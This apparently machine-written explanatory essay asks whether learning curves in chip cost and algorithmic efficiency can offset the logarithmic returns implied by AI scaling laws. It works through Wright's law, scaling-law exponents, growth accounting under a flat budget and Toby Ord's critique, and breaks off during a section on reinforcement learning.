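# Can learning curves in hardware and algorithms offset diminishing returns to scale in AI?

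## Learning curves, scaling laws and effective compute

Developers train an AI model by running a large mathematical function on data, measuring its errors and adjusting its internal numbers to reduce them. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which practitioners call compute and count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A model's errors shrink in a regular way as developers use more compute, but each further reduction takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. Meanwhile, chips deliver more compute per dollar every year, and researchers keep finding training methods that need less compute.

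Whether learning curves in hardware and algorithms can offset diminishing returns to scale depends on rates of growth. Engineers in aircraft factories faced a version of this question long before computers.

### The learning curve

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published an article on what determines the cost of airplanes. Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, dates the start of Wright's studies to 1922. Wright plotted cost against each airplane's sequence number and got a curve that fell steeply at first and then more and more gently. On logarithmic scales it looked like a straight line. Wright had little data. According to Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, one of his series stopped short of 150 airplanes and another short of 40.

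A straight line on two logarithmic scales is a power law:

c = c1 · Q^(-b)

Here Q is cumulative production (the number of units built so far), c is the cost of a unit, c1 is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(-b), whether the total goes from 10 units to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. The percentage saved at each doubling, 1 - 2^(-b), is the learning rate. Older writers often quoted the percentage of the cost that remains instead. According to dos Reis's *Manufacturing Progress Functions*, the most popular curve between 1930 and 1950 was the "80 per cent curve", which has a learning rate of 20%.

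A 20% learning rate means 2^(-b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth $51.20. After ten doublings, at unit 1,024, the cost is about $10.74. Each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same 20%, but requires as many new units as the factory has already built. Halving the cost takes 8.6 times the cumulative production, and cutting it to a tenth takes almost 1,300 times. So a learning curve has diminishing returns of its own, and costs fall at a steady percentage rate over time only if cumulative production grows exponentially.

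Cost in Wright's formula has been defined in two ways. Wright's c was the average cost of all the airplanes built so far. In the 1940s, J. R. Crawford, studying Second World War production, applied the same formula to the cost of each unit. American defence analysts now more commonly use Crawford's version, according to *Should a Production Rate Variable Be Included in Military Aircraft Learning Curves?* (Ahern, Ritschel and colleagues, 2025). The choice matters early in a production run. If the first unit costs $100 and the learning rate is 20%, the second unit costs $80 on Crawford's definition. On Wright's, the first two units average $80, so the second must cost $60.

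Wright gave four reasons for the decline. Workers became more proficient, the time spent setting up machines was spread over more airplanes, larger quantities justified better tooling, and better tooling with standard procedures let less skilled workers do the job. Mishina points out that these reasons closely follow Adam Smith's account of the division of labour in a pin factory. But Smith was writing about the scale of output at a given time, while the learning curve uses cumulative output. In a growing industry both rise together, which makes it hard to tell learning from economies of scale, and the formula doesn't identify the cause of the decline.

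The relationship is also called the experience curve or Wright's law. In machine learning, however, "learning curve" usually means the fall in a model's error as it trains longer or on more examples.

### Moore's law, and why the two look alike

Moore's law began as an observation about chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore noted that the number of components, such as transistors, on an integrated circuit was doubling about once a year, and in 1975 he revised the pace to about once every two years. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, explain that one can restate this as a fall in the cost per transistor over time, and in that form apply it to any technology. The generalized Moore's law is then

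c = B · e^(-mt)

where t is time in years, B is the cost at the start and m is the rate of decline. Production does not appear in it. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, describe the contrast this way: under Moore's law progress depends on time, and under Wright's law it depends on how much people make.

In most growing industries an observer could not tell the two apart. Devendra Sahal showed why in 1979, and the argument takes two lines. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g:

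Q = A · e^(gt), so t = ln(Q/A) / g

c = B · e^(-mt) = B · (Q/A)^(-m/g)

The second line is Wright's law with b = m/g. An exponential fall in cost and an exponential rise in production together produce a learning curve, even if the two are unrelated.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production growth changes pace. Suppose the learning rate is 20% and cumulative production doubles every two years. Cost then falls by about 10.6% a year, and a Moore's law fitted to the same history gives the same rate. If the doubling time then stretches to four years, the annual decline drops to about 5.4% under Wright's law but stays at 10.6% under Moore's law. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) caution in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that causation can also run the other way, since a cheaper product sells more and falling cost may therefore be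 driving production up.

### Scaling laws

The other regularity is the scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a language model's error to the compute, data and parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) used in training. Developers measure this error with a number called the loss. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability.

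Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. With the compute well divided between a larger model and more training, they found

L = (Cc / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and Cc is a constant that depends on details such as how the text is cut into tokens. The form is the same as Wright's, with loss in place of cost and compute in place of airplanes. The exponent is much smaller. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, and multiplying it by ten lowers the loss by 11%. To halve the loss, a developer has to double the compute twenty times over, which is a factor of about a million. Kaplan and colleagues fitted similar laws for parameters (exponent 0.076) and for data (0.095), each valid so long as the other ingredient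 is not in short supply. The three quantities are linked, since training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

A pure power law would eventually take the loss to zero, which is impossible, because nobody can predict every next word of real text. Later formulas therefore add a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general version as

L = L∞ + A · C^(-α)

in which L∞ is the floor and A and α come from fitting the curve to data. The best-known law of this kind is from 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published it along with a model named Chinchilla. It has one term for parameters and another for data, besides the floor:

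L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor. It also changed how developers divided their compute. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any increase into a bigger model, whereas the Chinchilla law has model and data growing at about the same pace.

Quoted exponents differ partly because some describe the total loss and others describe only the part above the floor, which is the part that training can remove. When compute is divided optimally, the loss above the Chinchilla floor falls as C^(-0.154), according to the survey of such fits in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). That exponent is about three times Kaplan's. For the total loss, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses a model based on the Chinchilla form and gets roughly C^(-1/20), which is close to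 Kaplan's result.

*Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) offers one explanation for why factories and neural networks follow curves of the same shape. In its model, a learner meets situations one at a time and masters each on first meeting it. If a few situations are common and a great many are rare, the learner soon masters the common ones, and its remaining errors come from rare situations that take longer and longer to encounter. Under suitable assumptions about the distribution of rare situations, the error falls as a power law. Novikov adds that other mechanisms produce curves of exactly the same shape, so the shape alone is not enough to identify the mechanism.

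### What a logarithmic axis hides

Charts of AI progress usually put compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications. Suppose a model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) rises by 10 points each time its developer multiplies the compute by ten. A model that scores 40% with 1 unit of compute will score 50% with 10 units, 60% with 100 and 70% with 1,000. On a logarithmic axis these scores form a straight line, so steady gains seem likely to continue. On an ordinary axis ten centimetres wide, the step from 40% to 50% fits in the first millimetre, and the step from 60% to 70% takes up nine centimetres.

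This pattern, in which each equal step in performance requires multiplying the input by the same factor, is called logarithmic returns. It is common on benchmarks, partly because a power law with a small exponent is hard to distinguish from a logarithm over a moderate range. Multiplying compute by x multiplies the loss by x^(-α), which is approximately 1 - α · ln x as long as α · ln x is small. With Kaplan's exponent and ten times the compute, the exact factor is 0.891 and the approximation gives 0.885. If the score improves roughly in proportion to the fall in loss, it rises with the logarithm of compute.

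That can hold only in the middle of a test's score range. A score cannot go below zero or above 100%, so the full curve flattens at both ends and forms an S. Novikov notes that marking each answer right or wrong is enough to produce this shape, even if the underlying learning process is not S-shaped.

### Inference compute

Developers use compute to run a finished model as well as to train it. This is called inference compute, and a model uses more of it when it works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early model built to do this. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) discusses two charts from o1's release that plot accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, against training compute and inference compute respectively. Accuracy rises in a roughly straight line on both charts, and the compute axes are logarithmic,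 so here too the returns were logarithmic.

A developer trains a model once but uses more compute every time the model answers. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model performs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it processes when running, and about 6 in training. (These figures omit a term that grows with the length of text the model has in view.) Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. An answer that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses 2 × 10^15 FLOP, so three billion such answers use as much compute as training. The compute per answer grows in proportion to the number of reasoning tokens.

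### Effective compute

Since a better training method can do the same work as more chips, researchers combine the two in a single quantity, effective compute. It is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and training compute in turn depends on money and on what money buys. Written out in full:

effective compute = spending × chip price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

Spending is the inflation-adjusted amount a developer pays for the chips used in a training run. It grows when the developer buys or rents more chips.

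Chip price-performance is the computing power that one inflation-adjusted dollar of chips provides. It rises when chips get faster at the same price or cheaper at the same speed. It excludes the cost of electricity, buildings and cooling. Multiplying these first two factors gives computing power. The amount of compute also depends on how long the run lasts and how fully it uses the chips.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled, and a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP relative to last year. Effective compute is therefore always measured against a base year. The gains may come from better model design, better training procedures or better use of the same compute budget. The move from Kaplan's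 division of compute to Chinchilla's is an example of the last, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) expresses the gain from it as a multiplier on compute. In practice, the measure usually also includes improvements in training data, because they are hard to separate from improvements in method.

Because the three factors multiply, their logarithms add. Under logarithmic returns, a tenfold gain in any one of them adds the same number of points to a benchmark score, whether it comes from a larger budget, cheaper chips or better algorithms. But the factors may not be independent. If spending levelled off, chips that follow Moore's law would keep improving at the same pace, while chips that follow a learning curve would improve more slowly because cumulative production would take longer and longer to double.

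A developer's budget limits how much it can spend. Making up for logarithmic returns therefore depends on whether the other two factors, chip price-performance and algorithmic efficiency, can together grow fast enough and for long enough.

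## What it would take to offset diminishing returns

Better chips and algorithms could offset diminishing returns in three senses. In the weakest, developers stop increasing their training budgets and capability still rises by about the same amount each year. In a stronger sense, efficiency gains fully replace the growth in spending, so capability keeps rising at today's pace on a flat budget. In the strongest, the yearly gain grows even on a flat budget.

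A flat budget is hypothetical for now. According to the November 2026 *Our latest work* page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. But if the cost of a training run rises 3.5-fold a year from $1 billion today, it will reach $150 billion in four years and more than $500 billion in five. Spending growth has to slow at some point, and a flat budget is the simplest case to calculate.

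### Steady progress needs exponential gains

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. For models built with the same methods and data, they take capability to be k · ln(training compute) plus a constant, and better methods raise the constant. With the three factors of effective compute written out, this becomes

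C = k · ln(S × P × A)

where S is spending, P is chip price-performance and A is algorithmic efficiency. (A constant that only sets the zero of the scale is left out.) The slope k is the number of points gained when effective compute rises by a factor of e, about 2.72. If the three factors grow exponentially at rates s, p and a, then

C(t) = C(0) + k · (s + p + a) · t

The logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, so capability rises by the same amount each year. If spending stops growing (s = 0), the yearly gain is smaller but still constant. Steady progress on a flat budget therefore requires only that chips and algorithms together keep improving by a fixed percentage a year.

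If algorithmic efficiency rose by the same absolute amount each year, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, capability would rise only with the logarithm of time, and each equal gain in capability would take longer than the last. To keep today's pace on a flat budget, p + a would have to rise to the current value of s + p + a. For progress to accelerate, p + a would have to keep rising, which means efficiency would have to grow faster than exponentially.

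### Where current growth comes from

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, and the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys rises 1.49-fold. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows roughly 5.2-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of fivefold for frontier language models (90% range 4 to 6). The dashboard also shows that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

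The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is much less certain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates that include 1.5× a year for small models and 3× a year for the initial training on text. In *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10× a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. The table shows calculations for three of these rates.

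| Algorithmic efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Share of its logarithmic growth from chips and algorithms | ECI points per year if spending stopped growing | Algorithmic gain per year needed to keep 14 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 7.8× | 39% | 5.5 | 5.3× |
| 3× | 16× | 54% | 7.6 | 10.5× |
| 10× | 52× | 68% | 9.6 | 35× |

Each source's share is the natural logarithm of its yearly factor divided by the sum of the three logarithms. The logarithm is 1.25 for spending, 0.40 for chips, and 0.41, 1.10 or 2.30 for algorithms, depending on the row. In the middle row, chips and algorithms together contribute 1.50 of the 2.75 total, or 54%. The slope k cancels out, so the shares don't depend on the units of capability.

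If spending stopped growing and the other two trends continued, progress would run at 39%, 54% or 68% of its present speed in the top, middle and bottom rows respectively. To keep today's pace, algorithms would also have to supply the factor of 3.5 per year that spending growth now contributes. In logarithmic terms, algorithmic progress would have to be about 4.1 times as fast as now in the top row, 2.1 times in the middle row and 1.5 times in the bottom row.

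The shares also depend on the spending figure. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that the hardware and energy cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Using 2.4 instead of 3.5 raises the shares to 48%, 63% and 76%. The trends also cover different periods. The chip trend starts in 2023, and Epoch AI notes that its gains came in spurts.

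The bottom row is in some tension with an estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, who put k at about 6.5 ECI points. At that slope, fivefold growth in training compute alone yields 10.5 points a year, which leaves only 3.5 of the 14 for algorithms, or about 1.7× a year. However, they compared ECI scores with compute across models generally. Bigger models also tend to be newer and better designed, so the estimate probably attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the slope within three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe. They found that at fixed training compute, algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year on their scale, out of a total of 0.55. But the slopes differed considerably between families, and the plausible range for that 0.3 is 0.1 to 0.5.

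All of these calculations assume that k stays the same at every scale, and they leave out the compute models use after training. They also assume that chips and algorithms would keep improving at the same speed if spending stopped growing.

### If the gains have to be bought

Suppose instead that chips get cheaper only because manufacturers make more of them. The cost of a chip, counted as a standard unit of computing power, then follows the learning curve c = c1 · Q^(-b), where Q is cumulative production. If the whole industry's customers spend a fixed amount S each year, they buy S/c units, so

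dQ/dt = S/c = (S/c1) · Q^b

Production creates experience, experience lowers the cost, and the lower cost lets the same money buy more production. How far this loop goes depends on b. For b below 1 the solution is

Q^(1-b) = Q0^(1-b) + (1-b) · (S/c1) · t

where Q0 is cumulative production at the start. Once the starting amount no longer matters much, Q grows as t^(1/(1-b)) and cost falls as t^(-b/(1-b)). These are powers of time, and they grow more slowly than any exponential. Capability depends on the logarithm of what the budget buys, so it rises only as k · b/(1-b) · ln t.

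At a 20% learning rate, b is about 0.32, and with a flat budget the elapsed time has to multiply by about 4.3 for the cost to halve. If chips reach a certain cost in year 10, they reach half of it in year 43 and a quarter of it in year 185. Costs fall even more slowly with flat output, the case that Pueyo (2019) works out in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*. Cheaper units then don't lead to more production, and the elapsed time has to multiply by 8.6 for each halving.

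Now let spending grow exponentially at rate g. Cumulative production settles into growth at rate g/(1-b), and cost falls at rate

b · g / (1-b)

When spending grows at a steady rate, cost falls exponentially, and on a chart the decline looks like Moore's law. Learning supplies a fraction b of the growth in what buyers get, and higher spending supplies the rest. At a 20% learning rate, b is about a third, however fast spending grows. Cost then falls by 28% a year if spending doubles every year, and by 15% a year if it doubles every two years.

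When such a boom ends and spending stays flat, the equation above implies that the industry behaves as if it had been learning on that flat budget for 1/g years, where g is the rate at which spending had been growing. If spending has been growing 3.5-fold a year (so g is 1.25 and 1/g is about 0.8 years) and the learning rate is 20%, the cost halves every 14 months during the boom. The next three halvings come 2.6, 14 and 63 years after spending levels off. Costs keep falling at first, so a forecaster might take another year or two of falling prices as proof that the trend was independent of spending.

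For a learning curve, flat spending has to be measured across the whole industry, because a developer that freezes its own budget still benefits from the chips its competitors buy. The derivation also assumes that prices follow costs and that no physical limit stops the improvement.

### The threshold at a 50% learning rate

The steepness of the learning curve determines how fast the cost of doubling cumulative production grows. Each doubling takes twice as many units as the last. At a 20% learning rate, those units cost 20% less each, so each doubling costs 1.6 times as much as the one before and, on a flat budget, takes 1.6 times as long.

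At b = 1, a 50% learning rate, each doubling costs the same as the last because it requires twice as many units at half the price. On a flat budget, doublings then occur at regular intervals, unit cost falls exponentially and capability rises linearly, so learning alone is enough for steady progress.

Above b = 1, every doubling is cheaper than the one before. At a 60% learning rate each takes 80% as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the next takes 0.8 years and the one after that 0.64, and the whole infinite series adds up to five years. Production would become infinite and cost would reach zero in finite time, so some omitted limit must stop the process before then. (Research has a parallel threshold: in the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, growth in algorithmic efficiency fizzles out, holds steady or accelerates depending on whether a similar exponent is below, at or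 above 1.)

Most measured learning curves fall below the threshold, though those for some computing hardware come close. The exponents in this table come from Lafond and colleagues' analysis of 51 products and technologies. The last column follows from the flat-spending formula.

| Technology | Exponent b | Learning rate | Elapsed time multiplies by this to halve cost on flat spending |
|---|---|---|---|
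| Wind turbines | 0.07 | 5% | about 8,700 |
| Solar panels | 0.38 | 23% | 3.1 |
| DRAM memory chips | 0.68 | 38% | 1.4 |
| Transistors | 0.85 | 44% | 1.13 |
| Hard disks | 0.91 | 47% | 1.07 |

A flat budget would effectively end the decline in the cost of wind turbines, while a transistor industry ten years into flat spending would need little more than another year to halve its costs. Seven of the 51 products, including milk and isopropyl alcohol, have exponents above 1. Those values deserve little weight because production of all seven grew slowly. Lafond and colleagues had to estimate how much manufacturers had made before the data began, and they explain that this correction is large for slow-growing products and pushes their exponents up.

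The large exponents for computing hardware may also be overestimates, because this kind of fit attributes the whole fall in cost to production, including any part that would have happened anyway.

### Time or money

Economists can allow for both causes at once. Pueyo, following the economist William Nordhaus, writes cost as

c = a · Q^(-b) · e^(-ht)

Here a is a constant and h is the rate at which cost falls with time alone, whatever the industry produces. When spending grows at rate g and b is below 1, cost in this formula falls at the rate

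(h + b · g) / (1-b)

On a flat budget, g is zero and costs fall at a rate of h/(1-b). If h is above zero, costs keep falling exponentially because learning amplifies the trend in time, so progress stays steady, though it may be very slow. Pueyo cites Nordhaus's estimate from American data of about 1% a year for h, and pairs it with a b of one third. With those values and a flat budget, costs would fall 1.5% a year and halve in 46 years.

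So a forecast for flat spending depends on how much of the past decline came from h and how much from b · g. The historical record is a poor guide because both explanations fit equally well when production grows steadily. For example, if chip price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year while spending on chips doubles every year, a 22% learning rate could account for the whole improvement. Separating the two requires production growth that fluctuates a lot, but Lafond and colleagues show that cumulative production grows smoothly even when yearly production is quite erratic.

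The same ambiguity applies to algorithms, where the relevant spending is on research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the case in which compute buys the gains. They assume that

dA/dt ∝ A^(1-β) · E^λ

where E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much more progress extra experiments bring, and β, which is positive, measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If experimental compute stops growing, efficiency rises only as a power of time, and capability again follows ln t.

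Whitfill and colleagues apply this to the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes at a stated success rate. The evaluation group METR found that the time horizon grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, they calculate that models would handle month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than if the exponential trend continued.

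Their assumption that algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth changes the growth accounting considerably. On a flat budget, cheaper chips would still increase compute 1.49-fold a year, compared with 5.2-fold now. In logarithms, that is 24% of the present rate. Algorithmic progress would slow by the same proportion, so all progress would fall to 24% of its present speed, or about 3.4 ECI points a year. This holds in every row of the table, whatever the current rate of algorithmic progress. If the chip gains also depend on spending, even this remaining progress would fade away over time.

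Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are the bottleneck for algorithmic progress. They tested one part of their model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This supports the link between compute and capability but gives little evidence about where better algorithms come from. When they add a growing number of human researchers as a second input, halving compute growth slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. This small difference depends on their estimates of how much researchers and compute each contribute.

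Algorithms may also depend on training compute more directly, because some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their efficiency gain grows with the compute used. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability, measured on a scale without the logarithm, equals min(A, T) · T, where T is training compute. Better algorithms raise A, which helps only while A is below T. If T stops growing, capability eventually stops growing too, however good the algorithms become. They also suggest why this might not happen in practice. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing, and under a lasting limit on compute they might look for methods that get more out of small runs.

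Anson Ho of Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was the more likely explanation. This seems to favour gains that don't need more compute. But by Ho's account, OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions of dollars on data, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. Spending can therefore grow fast even in a year when training compute stays roughly constant. Ho's observation doesn't show whether capabilities would keep improving on a flat research budget, which would be a much harder test.

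## The view that diminishing returns win

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, made the fullest case for this view in a series of essays in 2025. He accepts that the scaling laws have held remarkably consistently, but argues that they describe a very poor return on compute, which developers have overcome by multiplying their budgets. In his view, better algorithms have reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, but not the factor by which compute must grow for each further improvement. Budgets cannot multiply forever, so he expects scaling to contribute much less to progress in future.

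### Compute as the twentieth power of accuracy

In *The Scaling Paradox*, which Forethought published in January 2025, Ord starts from the 2020 scaling law, under which loss falls as compute to the power 0.05. He defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so that halving the loss doubles the accuracy. The law then becomes

C = K · a^20

where C is training compute, a is accuracy and K is a constant. Raising accuracy by 10% takes 6.7 times the compute, and doubling it takes about a million times. The corresponding powers are 11 for data and 13 for parameters. Computer scientists often treat a problem as tractable if the resources it needs grow as a power of the problem's size, but Ord notes that the powers they meet in practice are rarely higher than 3.

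He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that developers had already halved the error once through a millionfold scale-up. A second halving would take another factor of a million, he said, and a third was probably out of reach.

OpenAI's models show the same pattern. According to Forethought's essay, GPT-2 took 4 × 10^21 FLOP to train, GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 and GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25, or about 70 times as much at each step. Each model was clearly better than the last. But Ord remarks that in most areas of life, people would expect 70 times the resources to bring at least a perceptible improvement, and would see a constant need for such increases as a sign that the approach was failing.

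The power of 20 applies to the total loss, including the floor, and the power is much lower if we count only the loss that compute can remove. Suppose the floor is 1.7 and a model's loss is 2.2. No amount of compute will halve the total loss. But with the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, halving the removable 0.5 takes about 90 times the compute, instead of the million times implied by a power of 20. By this measure, each 70-fold increase in compute between GPT models removed nearly half of the remaining error. Compute still has to rise as the 6.5th power of accuracy, which is steep by the standards of computer science but much less steep than the 20th power.

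The floor also affects Ord's reading of the Chinchilla paper. The paper's plot of loss against compute bends on logarithmic axes, and he concludes that returns are even worse than a power law. In the example above, three successive tenfold increases in compute take the total loss from 2.2 to 2.05, 1.95 and 1.87. The percentage falls shrink from 6.8% to 5.1% and then 3.8%, so the plotted curve flattens, even though the removable part falls by 30% each time. At least part of the bend therefore comes from the floor. It is hard to say how much, because researchers estimate the floor by fitting a curve, and their estimate may include limits of the model design or the training data as well as the real unpredictability of text.

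A small change in loss can also go with a large change in what a model can do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the loss of the company's models under the name log-perplexity. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. On Ord's scale that is a 20% gain in accuracy. By the twentieth-power rule it would take about 37 times the effective compute, which is less than one of the 70-fold steps. (The rule comes from a different kind of text, so this is only a rough guide.)

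Those results came only partly from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not account for reinforcement learning.

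Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers uncertain, about half of recent progress does not show up in the pretraining loss. Ord's exponent is therefore a poor guide to how much compute the next useful ability will need.

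### Brute force

Ord makes a second argument from benchmark scores, where returns are logarithmic. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), he calls exponentially rising cost the typical sign of brute force, which means trying the most basic approach over and over. To check whether OpenAI's o1 did any better, he compared it with a brute-force experiment in which Bradley Brown and colleagues ran language models on the same problems tens, hundreds or thousands of times and kept the best answer. Between about 20% and 80%, their scores, like o1's, formed a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute. Ord concluded that the shape of o1's curve could not distinguish it from brute force, though he guessed that o1 was better.

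The straight line in the repeated-sampling experiment probably comes more from the spread of difficulty in the benchmarks than from the method. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, it needs about 1/p tries. In a benchmark where a quarter of the problems have a p between 1 in 10 and 1, a quarter between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and so on down to 1 in 10,000, each tenfold increase in tries solves roughly another quarter of the problems. That is a logarithmic return, even though the chance of failing every try on any single problem shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. A much more sophisticated method could also produce a straight line if it faced the same spread of difficulty. So logarithmic returns are weak evidence that a method is crude, though they are still expensive.

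The expense was most obvious with o3. OpenAI announced that it had scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people, compared with 32% for the best o1 result. Ord points out in Forethought's essay that the high-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the low-compute version of o1. It cost about $3,000 per task, against about $3 for an untrained person. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for this benchmark and hadn't tested the two models at equal cost, so the scores gave little idea of how much better o3 was for the same money. Ord thought efficiency gains would take about five years to make that performance economical.

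### Lower constants and better exponents

Ord argued in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* that better algorithms don't remove these diminishing returns. He put their contribution at a factor of about 3 a year, which lowers the compute needed for a given level of quality, but improving quality still takes exponentially more compute. Computer scientists don't usually regard a constant-factor reduction as great progress on an exponential problem.

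His example of something better is alpha-beta pruning, a technique used in game-playing programs. In a game with 30 possible moves per turn, a program that examines every line of play has to evaluate 729 million positions to look six moves ahead. Alpha-beta pruning skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move. If the program happens to examine good moves first, it needs to evaluate only about 54,000 positions. The number of positions still rises exponentially with depth, but the exponent is half as large. A computer ten times as fast can look 0.7 moves further ahead without pruning and 1.4 moves further with it.

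On a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, a lower constant moves the curve to the left, and a smaller exponent makes it steeper. Forethought's essay on such charts gives an example of a steeper curve from METR, which measured how well people and language models did on machine-learning research tasks under different time budgets. The human scores climbed much faster with extra time. Ord wants developers to show that their curves have become steeper, or that the ceiling on the score has risen, by publishing whole curves that overlap in cost.

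But progress can be steady without a steeper curve. Cutting the constant by a factor of 3 every year is the same as tripling algorithmic efficiency every year, and that exponential growth raises capability by a fixed amount each year even on a flat budget.

Ord's own figures imply that a flat budget would slow progress seriously but not come close to halting it. He took compute growth as fourfold a year and algorithmic progress as threefold, which together increase effective compute twelvefold. At that rate, a 70-fold increase in effective compute takes 1.7 years. With a flat budget, he would still have the threefold gain from algorithms and the 1.4-fold gain he cites for chips. The same increase would then take three years, so progress would run at a little under 60% of its former speed.

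Diminishing returns win outright only if the constant stops falling. Ord thinks algorithmic gains will run out eventually, but guesses that more than three orders of magnitude remain. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, three orders of magnitude would last just over six years. He also treats the algorithmic trend as separate from compute growth. If the two are linked, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a flat budget would slow progress more than his figures imply. However, some changes in method may steepen the curve as well as shift it.

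### Reinforcement learning

According to Ord, the growth of pretraining stalled around 2024, and developers turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), he used OpenAI's two charts of o1's AIME accuracy to examine how much these new uses of compute improve performance. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but both axes span a factor of about 100. Over that range, extra inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while extra reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.

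The reinforcement-learning line is about half as steep as the inference line, so reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain. Matching a tenfold increase in inference therefore takes about 100 times more reinforcement learning, and matching a 100-fold increase takes about 10,000 times more. A chart from o3's launch fits this pattern, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. Unlike the twentieth power, the comparison also holds on a different scale. When performance is measured by the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, which allows for the flattening near 0% and 100%, the reinforcement-learning line on the o1 charts is still half as steep.

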